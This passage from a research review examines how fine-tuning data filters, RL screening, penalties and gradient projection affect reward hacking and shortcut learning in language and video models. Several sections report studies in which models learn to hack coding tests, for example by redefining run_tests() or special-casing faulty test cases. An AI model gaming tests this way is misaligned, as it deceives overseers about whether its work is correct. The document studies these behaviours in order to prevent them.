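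After fine-tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts new problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward was the proxy plus a small amount for correct formatting. Two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Several of the other six learned to hack when they trained first on the 15,599 examples. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking 96.3 per cent of the problems when it always chose its most likely next token, but Llama 3.1 8B still did not hack.

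Immediately after fine-tuning, all of these models had hacking rates close to zero. The rates began to rise only during reinforcement learning, usually within 100 steps. A developer who tested the fine-tuned models for hacking would have seen little sign of a problem with the data.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, a judge looked for programs that hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed those tests, the share that did this rose from 3 per cent before any training to 38 per cent after both stages.

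Khalifa and colleagues then deleted all the hacked solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version drove the true reward to zero. Reducing the reward for hacks worked better than instructions, though it required checking for hacks throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend filtering the fine-tuning data wherever an exact check exists, because developers need to run that check only once.

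This is about as good a result as a filter can have, but it comes from a single model. Filtering also would not have helped the two models that learned to hack without any bad examples, because training on clean data doesn't teach a model to avoid a loophole it later discovers.

The experiments give less guidance on how many hacks a filter can safely miss. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. With 5 per cent, hacking started later, and in two of the models it also levelled off lower, at about 19 and 40 per cent instead of 45 to 52 per cent. They conclude that the share of bad examples matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number did. But in a dataset of fixed size, the share and the number rise together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. Comparing Khalifa and colleagues' two experiments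 tells us more, because Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20 per cent of the time after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but about 80 per cent of the time after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. This suggests that the share matters here, although the larger dataset also gave the model more training.

### Honest answers written under a bad prompt

Deleting every hack had the opposite result in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong forum post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025). They generated answers with a prompt that encourages hacking, removed the hacks, and trained on the remaining answers without that prompt.

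The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong one. The researchers counted any such program as a hack. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that told it to satisfy every test, adding exceptions for faulty ones if necessary. With this prompt, 28 per cent of its answers were hacks.

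They sampled ten answers to each problem and used an LLM judge to select one that was not a hack. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem. They also inspected the selected answers by hand. The final dataset had 146 examples, each with an honest program.

GPT-4o-mini then trained on these examples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before. When it trained on the same examples with the system prompt, it hacked less often. Both runs used the same honest programs, so the increase must come from pairing them with an ordinary prompt.

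The model had written out its reasoning before each program, but the filter judged only the program. A later analysis found that half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, but decided to implement the correct logic first. Its program was correct, so the example stayed in the dataset. Most of the reasoning texts were less suspicious. In a random sample of ten, the researchers rated two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

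### Why the honest endings did not cancel the reasoning

The reasoning is part of the response, so it counts towards the loss. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the program, then

$$\log p_\theta(r, a \mid x) = \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

The example's gradient is likewise the sum of a part from the reasoning and a part from the program. Keeping the example keeps both parts, much as keeping a correctly labelled example can also keep a shortcut. Even a perfect label for the program gives a filter no information about the reasoning's contribution.

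The two parts are also unlikely to have equally strong effects on the model. As in the "Paris" example, training on a token the model already expects barely changes the weights. GPT-4o-mini wrote an honest program 72 per cent of the time even when the prompt encouraged hacking, so the honest programs probably taught it little. Reasoning about passing the tests by any means is less common after an ordinary prompt, so it probably taught the model more. One reader of the post suggested this explanation and added that models tend to make their answers consistent with their reasoning, so a change in the reasoning would carry over to the program.

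A small calculation shows how honest examples could then increase hacking. Let $T$ stand for reasoning that aims at passing the tests, and suppose that the model hacks only after such reasoning. The rate of hacking is then

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(T)\,P(\text{hack} \mid T)$$

Suppose the model reasons this way 10 per cent of the time and hacks in half of those cases, which gives a hacking rate of 5 per cent. Training on honest examples teaches it that such reasoning, $T$, usually ends in an honest program, so $P(\text{hack} \mid T)$ falls from 50 to 30 per cent. But if the examples also raise $P(T)$ from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall hacking rate rises to 9 per cent.

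The same data could instead reduce hacking in a model that already hacks often. Suppose $P(T)$ starts at 80 per cent and the initial rate of hacking is 40 per cent. Training on examples in which only a third of the reasoning is of this kind might lower $P(T)$ to 60 per cent. If $P(\text{hack} \mid T)$ were then 30 per cent, the rate of hacking would fall to 18 per cent.

Experiments with other models fit this account. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on the honest examples that GPT-4o-mini had written. Training without the system prompt made GPT-4o hack more than before, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every model, however, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

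Subliminal learning mostly depends on the teacher and the student being the same model. Because the effect in these experiments also appeared in other models, ariana_azarbal and colleagues conclude that it was not purely subliminal. They say subliminal learning may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

### Objections to the experiment

Some readers of the post objected that the labels might not be perfect, since a language model had assigned them. The researchers replied that 146 examples were few enough to check many by hand. They had also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. In addition, they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, in which the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs. That version needed no judge, because the researchers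 knew in advance which program was the hack. These replies largely settle the question of labels. However, 146 examples of one kind of task are still a narrow basis for conclusions, and the researchers themselves caution that the effect may not hold in other settings.

Another reader suspected that the selection of problems was the cause. Some problems are hard to hack, and on those a model may be able to do little more than talk about a hack without carrying it out. If the filter mostly removed the easily hacked problems, the remaining data could favour hacking in a way that had little to do with reasoning in general. The researchers replied that most problems where hacks were common had stayed in, because sampling ten answers per problem had usually produced an honest one.

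The most serious gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the programs alone. If the reasoning causes the effect, removing it from the examples should remove most of the increase in hacking. If hacking still rose, the honest programs themselves would have to be the cause, which would look much more like subliminal learning. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable, as would one with rewritten reasoning. They also predicted that selecting answers to halve the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by about 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 per cent in the other models. Until someone runs these experiments, the reasoning is the most plausible cause but unproven.

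The post found that training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on examples that were all hacks. Readers also questioned this comparison, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. The fairer comparison is with training on hacked examples that also lacked the prompt, which produced the most hacking. Deleting the hacks therefore reduced hacking, but not to GPT-4o-mini's original level.

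TurnTrout sees the result as support for his older argument that training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded answer. One reader replied that the experiment tests a narrower claim, because the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to reproduce and so predictably became more common. The experiment doesn't test whether training also strengthens hidden computations that never appear in the text. It might not, because the update favours the easiest way to produce the same tokens, which may differ from the way the model originally produced them. The narrower claim is enough to show that a judge filtering the data should read the reasoning as well as the answer.

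It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and few developers would deliberately generate data with a prompt that encourages cheating. Countdown-Code is closer to normal practice, and a filter based only on outcomes worked there, even though the examples included summaries of the teacher's reasoning. This is likely because o4-mini cheated only occasionally and without encouragement, so the reasoning behind its honest solutions probably had little to do with cheating. If so, the prompt used to generate a dataset matters as well as the model, and developers should be more suspicious of the remaining examples when the filter removed a large share of the data.

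### Screening and penalties in reinforcement learning

Developers can also filter during reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own latest attempts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, call this screening. The training algorithm leaves flagged answers out when it compares answers with one another, and they contribute nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward. The alternative is a penalty, which keeps the flagged answer in the comparison but lowers its reward.

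The three researchers had first compared the two methods in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and told it in the instructions that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. The model could exploit a loophole by defining its own version of this function, which would replace the real one. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 per cent of its answers.

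After 200 steps of training with neither a penalty nor screening, the model hacked 79 per cent of the time. With perfect labels, a penalty kept the rate at about 0 per cent, while screening let it rise to 0.9 per cent. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Both methods left the model slightly better at programming than one trained without the loophole. The rate under screening was low, but any rise is odd because the reward from a hack had never entered an update. In the November 2026 follow-up, hacking emerged in 4 of 10 runs under perfect screening.

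The explanation is that screening keeps some answers that overwrite the tests. If such an answer also solves the problem correctly, the researchers don't count it as a hack, because it would have passed the real tests. Screening therefore keeps it, and the model gets the full reward. With neither method in place, these answers made up 14 per cent of the trained model's answers, and hacks made up another 79 per cent.

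### A group of 16 answers

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples 16 answers to each problem and scores each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, $A_i$, is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the 2025 experiment, an answer received a reward of 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests.

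Suppose 10 of the 16 answers overwrite the tests, and 8 of these 10 are wrong. The other 6 leave the tests alone, and 2 of them are correct. With no intervention, 12 answers get a reward of 3.5 and 4 get 0.5. Screening drops the 8 hacks (the wrong answers that overwrite the tests) and recalculates the average from the remaining 8 answers. A penalty of 3 keeps all 16 but reduces the reward of each hack to 0.5. The table gives the advantage of each answer.

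| Kind of answer | Number | No intervention | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests, wrong solution (hack) | 8 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Overwrites the tests, correct solution | 2 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Leaves the tests alone, correct solution | 2 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Leaves the tests alone, wrong solution | 4 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Total for the 10 answers that overwrite the tests | 10 | +5.8 | +2.0 | −1.2 |

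The total in the last row roughly measures how strongly the update encourages the model to overwrite the tests. Screening reduces the total but leaves it positive, because the 8 hacks contribute nothing and the 2 correct solutions both have a positive advantage. Under the penalty, those 2 solutions have even larger advantages, but the 8 hacks now count against overwriting and outweigh them.

Screening also distorts the comparison between answers that overwrote the tests and answers that didn't, because it removes wrong answers only if they overwrote the tests. Among the 8 remaining answers, both that overwrote the tests are correct, but only 2 of the 6 that left them alone are. Overwriting the tests therefore looks like a sign of good work, even though 8 of the 10 answers that did it before screening were wrong.

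The model can then start overwriting the tests on nearly every problem, after which a wrong solution will usually be a hack. This seems to have happened in a run that Wong and colleagues examined. Screening had correctly removed all the hacks, but most of the remaining answers still overwrote the tests, either alongside a correct solution or in a failed attempt to hack. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty, without which the model never learns that the hack is the bad part.

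A broader label would help. If screening dropped all 10 answers that overwrote the tests, two correct solutions would be lost, but the dropped answers would contribute nothing to the update. The update would then no longer reward overwriting, though it wouldn't discourage it either. A fine-tuning filter has the same limitation, because it gives each example a weight of 0 or 1, never a negative weight.

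Penalties have drawbacks when the labels are imperfect. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels at random and trained with less accurate detectors. At the same level of accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty. This is probably because penalizing a wrongly flagged answer discourages good programming, while screening only removes that answer from training. But hacking rose above 20 per cent in four of the screening runs and in only one of the penalty runs.

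In that one run, the labels were 90 per cent accurate and the penalty was too small. A hack the detector caught earned 0.5, and one it missed earned 3.5, so the average reward for hacking was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so on a problem the model could not solve, hacking earned a higher average reward than an honest attempt.

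## Why removing examples can leave a shortcut in place

In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a broader label could have caught the correct solutions that overwrote the tests. Examples that promote a shortcut, such as the refund ticket, are even harder for a filter to catch because no single example contains anything wrong.

### Right answers that teach the wrong rule

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, taught two small models to use letter case as a shortcut for classifying sentences as positive or negative. Singh put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, which left every label correct. With 99 per cent of the training examples altered, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.0 per cent on unaltered sentences, no better than guessing, compared with 93.2 per cent when no examples were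 altered. Gemma 3 1B's score fell from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. Even with 90 per cent altered, the models scored 14.4 and 17.4 points lower on unaltered sentences than on sentences with the cue.

These figures come from single runs on 2,000 examples, and the damage varied with the set-up. In another experiment, with 10,000 examples, Llama scored 69.6 per cent at the same 99 per cent ratio. A different cue, the prefix "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", harmed Gemma less, leaving its score at 84.2 per cent.

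Filters based on quality or harm scores would keep most examples that contain the shortcut. A filter that removes high-loss examples as likely mislabelled would also keep most of them, because the model learns them quickly, so their loss is low.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested a wider range of cues in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. In one dataset, the cue was an irrelevant date, such as 1947, in correct answers to questions about a document. In another, the cue was a maths answer between 1 and 5. They made two versions of each dataset, with the cue in 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. They also compared SFT with DPO and KTO, two preference methods that learn from both good and bad answers, and trained 162 models in total.

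Adding more of the cue often lowered accuracy, but some maths scores rose slightly. SFT did better than the preference methods on most of the document questions, with accuracy of roughly 40 to 48 per cent compared with 30 to 34 per cent. The preference methods did better on maths. One possible reason for SFT's advantage on the document questions is that SFT trains the model only on good answers, so the model can learn to include dates but not that a date separates good answers from bad ones. The study did not test filtering, but its results suggest that a correlation in the data is a poor guide to how much damage training will do.

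### A model with two features

A small logistic model shows why deletion is an expensive remedy. Each of 100 examples has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and two features. The true feature always equals the label. The shortcut feature equals the label in 90 examples and has the opposite sign in the other 10. The model gives each feature a weight, and its loss on an example is

$$\ell(w) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}\big)$$

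When both weights are zero, the model gives each label a probability of one half, and each example contributes $\frac{\eta}{2}\,(y x_1,\, y x_2)$ to the first update. That is $\frac{\eta}{2}(1, 1)$ for a matching example and $\frac{\eta}{2}(1, -1)$ for an exception. The sum is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[90\,(1, 1) + 10\,(1, -1)\Big] = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(100,\ 80)$$

So the shortcut gets four-fifths as much weight as the true feature, even though the true feature alone would predict every label. The table shows how different interventions change this first update, omitting the constant $\eta/2$.

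| Intervention | Examples left | True feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Delete 50 at random (average) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Delete the 10 exceptions | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Delete 40 matching examples | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Delete 80 matching examples | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Project out the shortcut | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Deletion cancels the shortcut only when it leaves equal numbers of matching examples and exceptions. With 90 matching examples and 10 exceptions, that means deleting 80 of the 90. This also removes four-fifths of the training signal for the true feature, because an example's weight scales the true-feature and shortcut parts together. Projection sets the shortcut part to zero and leaves the true-feature part unchanged. In general, if a share $p$ of $N$ examples match the shortcut, deletion has to remove $N(2p-1)$ of them. With 10,000 examples and a 99 per cent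 match, it removes 9,800. If every example matches, no balanced subset exists.

Both remedies require a developer to know which feature is spurious. Deleting the right 80 examples also requires knowing which examples match that feature, and projection requires knowing its direction in the model's weights. Projection leaves the true feature intact here only because the two features have separate weights. If their directions overlapped, projection would also remove some of the true feature.

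After the first step, the examples with the highest loss are the wrong ones to remove. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weights become 1.0 and 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15 on the matching examples but only to 0.60 on the exceptions. A filter that deleted the ten examples with the highest loss would delete all ten exceptions, which are the only evidence against the shortcut. Training on the remaining 90 would give the model no reason to prefer the true feature.

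Further training increases the true feature's weight relative to the shortcut's very slowly. The shortcut's weight keeps growing until the gradients from the two groups cancel, at about 1.1. The true feature's weight grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the gradients shrink as the loss does. It takes about 49,000 steps to reach 10 times the shortcut's weight and about 2.9 billion to reach 20 times. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes the same problem for losses of this type, where later gradients take exponentially long to remove the spurious component, if they remove it at all.

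This model still classifies every example correctly as long as the true feature is clear, but the shortcut can cause errors when the true feature is faint. If the true feature has half its usual strength and the shortcut points to the wrong label, the correct label's score after one step is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the model gets the example wrong.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, in about 90 per cent of which a shortcut predicted the correct label. The shortcut feature was ten times as large as the true one, and the data included 298 features of pure noise. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but less than 40 per cent on test data where the shortcut was reversed. It had relied on the shortcut for most of the training examples and used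 the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

Their result depends on the enlarged shortcut and the noise, but it shows that a model can use a shortcut even when the true feature is perfectly reliable. They attribute this partly to the loss function, which rewards ever larger margins. In the same setting, with fewer features than examples, they prove that a linear classifier with equal margins on all examples would use only the true feature.

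### Video questions answered without the video

The clearest test of filtering against a shortcut comes from models that answer questions about videos, because researchers can measure the shortcut by giving the model the question without the clip. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with Something-Something v2, a collection of clips that show simple actions with objects, each labelled from a template such as "Moving [something] up". They turned the clips into multiple-choice questions whose wrong options mostly named the same objects but a different movement or outcome, so answering should require watching the clip.

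They then filtered the training questions by having the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer each one three times without the video, with the options in a different order each time. They deleted every question it answered correctly all three times. This removed 10.4 per cent of the training questions, leaving 56,922. They filtered the evaluation questions in the same way. After fine-tuning the model on the filtered data, they tested it on the filtered evaluation questions and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written options. The table gives accuracy with the full input and with the text alone.

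| Test | Model | Full input | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Something-Something v2 | After fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | Before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After fine-tuning | 61.1% | 38.3% |

On the first test, fine-tuning looks successful when the model is given the video. Without the video, the model still answers half the questions correctly, although the filter had removed every question that the base model could reliably answer that way. The effect appeared after one pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 training examples. It also appeared in all seven models tested, from five language-model families, with a rise of at least 20 points in each.

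The rises somewhat overstate what the models learned, because the filter deleted questions that the base model got right, which pushed that model's text-only score below chance. Random guessing would score 25.7 per cent on the first test, so the fine-tuned model is about 24 points above chance. Perception Test questions have three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent, and 38.3 per cent is only about 5 points better.

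Two other measurements give better evidence of harm on Perception Test. Without the video, the fine-tuned model's uncertainty over the options was 33 per cent of the maximum, so it was confident in answers that were mostly wrong. When Shin and colleagues blocked the connections that carry information from the video to the text, the fine-tuned model kept 45.7 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 25.2 per cent for the base model. The two models were equally accurate with nothing blocked, but the fine-tuned one relied less on the video.

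### What the base model did not yet know

The filter missed the shortcut because it tested the base model instead of the trained one. The filter's decision depends on $p_{\theta_0}(y \mid t)$, the probability that the base model, with weights $\theta_0$, gives the right answer $y$ from the question's text $t$. Training moves the model towards $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid t)$, which is how well the text predicts the answer in this dataset. The base model wasn't trained on the dataset, so its probabilities can't reflect a regularity that exists only there.

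The way the questions were built suggests one such regularity. Eight of the 16 groups of related actions had only two templates, so the researchers added two options from similar groups, which were never correct there. A model that learned only to rule out these added options would score 50 per cent on those questions without the video, and about 36 per cent across the whole evaluation set. The rest of the rise to 49.8 per cent would have to come from other regularities, such as one template being correct more often than another.

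Shin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results on other data are consistent with it. When they fine-tuned on two datasets with freely written options, NExT-QA and STAR, text-only accuracy rose by 8.1 and 11.6 points, much less than with the templates. If the extra options are part of the cause, writing better wrong options would help more than deleting questions. But someone would first have to notice the pattern. The researchers reshuffled the options in every pass, which removes any pattern in their positions, and text-only accuracy barely changed.

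In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that testing an untrained model is a poor way to predict what it will learn in training. They trained Qwen2-7B on the text of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the text of the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, its average score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. One pattern in the benchmark is that "2" is the answer to over half of the counting questions, which the base model could not have known before this training.

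Before training, text-only scores were close to chance on both the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) and MMStar (24.2), a benchmark built to require the image. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4. On MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned little from training on the text. A filter that removes questions the base model can answer without images would delete many of the MMMU questions and keep most of the VSI-Bench ones, even though a model can gain more from shortcuts in the VSI-Bench questions.

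### AFLite and filters that train first

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) looks for unknown regularities by training a model on part of the data and deleting the examples that the model predicts too easily. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method and used it to build a dataset of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then tested it more widely.

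AFLite starts by fine-tuning a language model on a small part of the data, which it then discards. This model converts every remaining example into a list of numbers. The algorithm splits the examples at random many times, trains a simple classifier on one part of each split, and has it predict the labels of the other part. An example's predictability score is

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions of } y_i \text{ when } i \text{ was held out}}{\text{all predictions of } y_i \text{ when } i \text{ was held out}}$$

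AFLite deletes a batch of the most predictable examples, then recalculates the predictability scores, because each deletion changes what a model can learn from the remaining data. It repeats this until too few examples score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a target size.

The main test used SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has a well-known shortcut in the second sentence, which alone was enough for the language model RoBERTa to get 72 per cent of the labels right. AFLite reduced the dataset to 182,000 pairs. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on these and tested it on HANS, where the two sentences share many words but the second does not follow from the first.

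| HANS test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in a different order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Second sentence is a continuous part of the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Second sentence is a complete phrase of the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Training on AFLite's selection gave better results on all three tests than training on the full data or a random selection of the same size, and nobody had to name the shortcut. But even after AFLite had deleted two-thirds of the data, the model still got most of the pairs in the last two rows wrong. Results on other tests were mixed, and some scores were slightly lower than with the full dataset.

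A stricter filter left 92,000 pairs. RoBERTa scored 62.6 per cent when trained and tested on the filtered data, compared with 92.6 per cent on the original data. Given only the second sentence of each pair, it still scored 48.5 per cent, so some of the shortcut had probably survived. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 per cent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are genuinely easy. Its classifier uses the whole input, so an example gets the same score whether the true feature or the shortcut makes it predictable.

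The loss of good data can outweigh the benefit of filtering. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier scored 10.4 per cent after training on the 40 per cent of ImageNet that AFLite kept. Training on a random 40 per cent gave 8.5 per cent, but training on the full dataset gave 20.6 per cent.

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to clean benchmarks rather than training data. They hid the images and videos from the scoring model, so the questions it could still answer were those with a shortcut in their text. After deleting 54 per cent of VSI-Bench, they measured how much better a fine-tuned model did with the video than without it. The gap grew from 12.4 points to between 14.1 and 14.7, while random deletion left it at about 12. Filtering with rules written by hand for each type of question widened it to 16.7, so knowing the shortcut still helped.

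Shin and colleagues did not compare their method with a filter like AFLite. They argue that cleaning the data further would require naming the regularity, but AFLite doesn't require that. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against filtering with an untrained model, but much weaker evidence against filtering in general.

### When deletion is enough

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report large gains from a similar filter in *Watch Before You Answer*. They took 263,071 questions about videos and images, deleted the 30.9 per cent that GPT-5-mini answered correctly from the text, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on three video benchmarks was 4.6 to 6.2 points higher than that of a model trained on all the questions. On the benchmark questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text, the gain was 3.5 to 5.0 points.

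GPT-5-mini is a stronger model than the one being trained, so it may have detected more of the shortcuts in advance. Models may also learn fewer shortcuts from reinforcement learning than from SFT. But the full-data model, Video-R1, was built by other researchers, who began with a stage of supervised training. That stage may explain part of the gap, because a supervised version of the same base model averaged 50.9 per cent, below the untrained model's 54.6. The main comparison also has no control in which examples were removed at random, and it does not measure whether text-only accuracy rose during training.

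Deletion can also work when a few examples account for most of what teaches the model the shortcut. In the two-feature model, all examples push equally hard at first, but later an example pushes harder the worse the model fits it. If the true feature already gives one example a margin of 4 and another a margin of 0.2, the second pushes 25 times as hard. When the true feature is faint in an example, the shortcut is the easier way to reduce the remaining loss.

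In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 of an image classifier's training images, all from one class and making up 0.2 per cent of the training set. They later drew the same line through test images of another class. The line caused the classifier to mislabel almost none of these test images when the 100 training images were the easiest in their class, but almost all of them when the training images were the hardest.

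The researchers then trained a classifier to tell men from women on photographs in which only men wore glasses. Deleting the hardest tenth of the photographs with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but deleting up to 97 per cent of the easiest ones did not help.

This is the reverse of AFLite, which deletes the easiest examples. Which examples to delete seems to depend on how strong the shortcut is. In the photographs, only a minority of the men wore glasses, so the examples with the shortcut were spread evenly from easy to hard. Deleting the hardest examples in each class removed the damaging ones without anyone having to identify glasses as the shortcut. When a shortcut covers most of a class, the examples that match it become easy to learn, and the hardest examples are mostly the exceptions, which the model needs. A developer who doesn't know how strong the shortcut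 is can't tell whether to delete the easiest or the hardest examples.

For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used labels marking which examples contain the cue. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74.8 to 90.9 per cent. On MultiNLI, where words such as "not" often appear in contradictions, it rose from 65.9 to 75.9 per cent. But a method that uses such labels to give poorly performing groups more weight, without deleting any examples, had reached 77.7 per cent on MultiNLI.

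A filter has to delete examples before the model learns the shortcut from them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes classifiers that had already learned a shortcut from a small number of examples. Training them for another 70 passes over the data without those examples left the shortcut almost as strong as before.

### Projecting the update away from the text

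Shin and colleagues propose to leave the data unchanged and restrict the update. Their method, VETO (Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection), resembles the last row of the two-feature table. The direction of the shortcut is unknown, so VETO blocks nearly all the directions the text uses when there is no video.

To find them, the algorithm runs the base model on the text of 400 questions kept out of training and records the input $h_j$ to each layer at every token. For each layer, it computes

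$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j h_j^{\top}$$

and takes the leading eigenvectors of $C$, which are the directions in which the inputs are largest. It keeps enough of them to account for 95 per cent of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this takes about 250 directions out of 3,584. If $U$ is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the projection is $P = I - UU^{\top}$. After every training step, VETO replaces the LoRA matrix $A$ with $AP$. For any input $u$ made up only of the blocked directions, $Pu = 0$, so

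$$(W + \gamma BAP)\,u = Wu$$

The layer therefore responds to such an input exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The model keeps what it could already do with text but can't learn new responses along the blocked directions. It can still learn from the video, because the video moves part of the activity at the text tokens outside those directions.

The table compares VETO with other remedies on Something-Something v2. LMH first trains a text-only model, then reduces the main model's gradient on questions where the text alone is enough to answer. mDPO is a preference method that penalises the model when an answer stays equally likely with most of the video blacked out.

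| Method | Full input | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| LMH | 83.4% | 32.6% |
| mDPO | 87.0% | 45.3% |
| Projection away from random directions | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| Projection once, after training | 82.4% | 21.6% |
| VETO | 89.2% | 25.3% |

With VETO, text-only accuracy is about chance, and full accuracy is only 0.4 points lower. Blocking the same number of random directions has no effect, so the choice of directions matters. The timing also matters, because projecting once at the end removes the shortcut but discards things the model had learned along those directions. VETO instead makes the model learn the task by other means from the first step. An epoch takes about 6 per cent longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

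On Perception Test, VETO raised full accuracy from 61.1 to 64.3 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning left it unchanged. On five other benchmarks, VETO beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.5 to 3.4 points. These gains are modest, and each figure is based on three training runs. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat the base model on four of those five benchmarks, so its result on Perception Test is unusually poor. The finding of lower text-only accuracy with VETO is better supported. It held for all seven models, and for training on NExT-QA and STAR, where text-only accuracy rose by only 1.3 points with VETO.

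The method has been tried only with LoRA and multiple-choice questions. The blocked directions may not cover the whole shortcut, and blocking them also prevents legitimate learning from text. For example, it might be harder for a model to learn the names of surgical instruments from its fine-tuning questions.

VETO also works only if withholding part of the input separates the evidence from the shortcut. In the support tickets, the customer's predicament and the word "refund" are both text, so no version of the input contains the shortcut without the evidence. SART, which Cao and colleagues propose for language models, instead flags suspicious examples with a measure called ShortcutScore, then corrects their gradients.

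## Correcting shortcut gradients instead of removing examples

Cao and colleagues designed SART (shortcut-aware reasoning training) for correctly labelled examples, like the refund ticket, that promote a shortcut. They argue that filters can't find such examples and that deleting them would waste the useful part of their gradients. SART therefore uses gradients both to find the examples and to correct what the model learns from them. It did far better than filtering in their tests, but the tests give little support to their argument.

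### ShortcutScore and the correction

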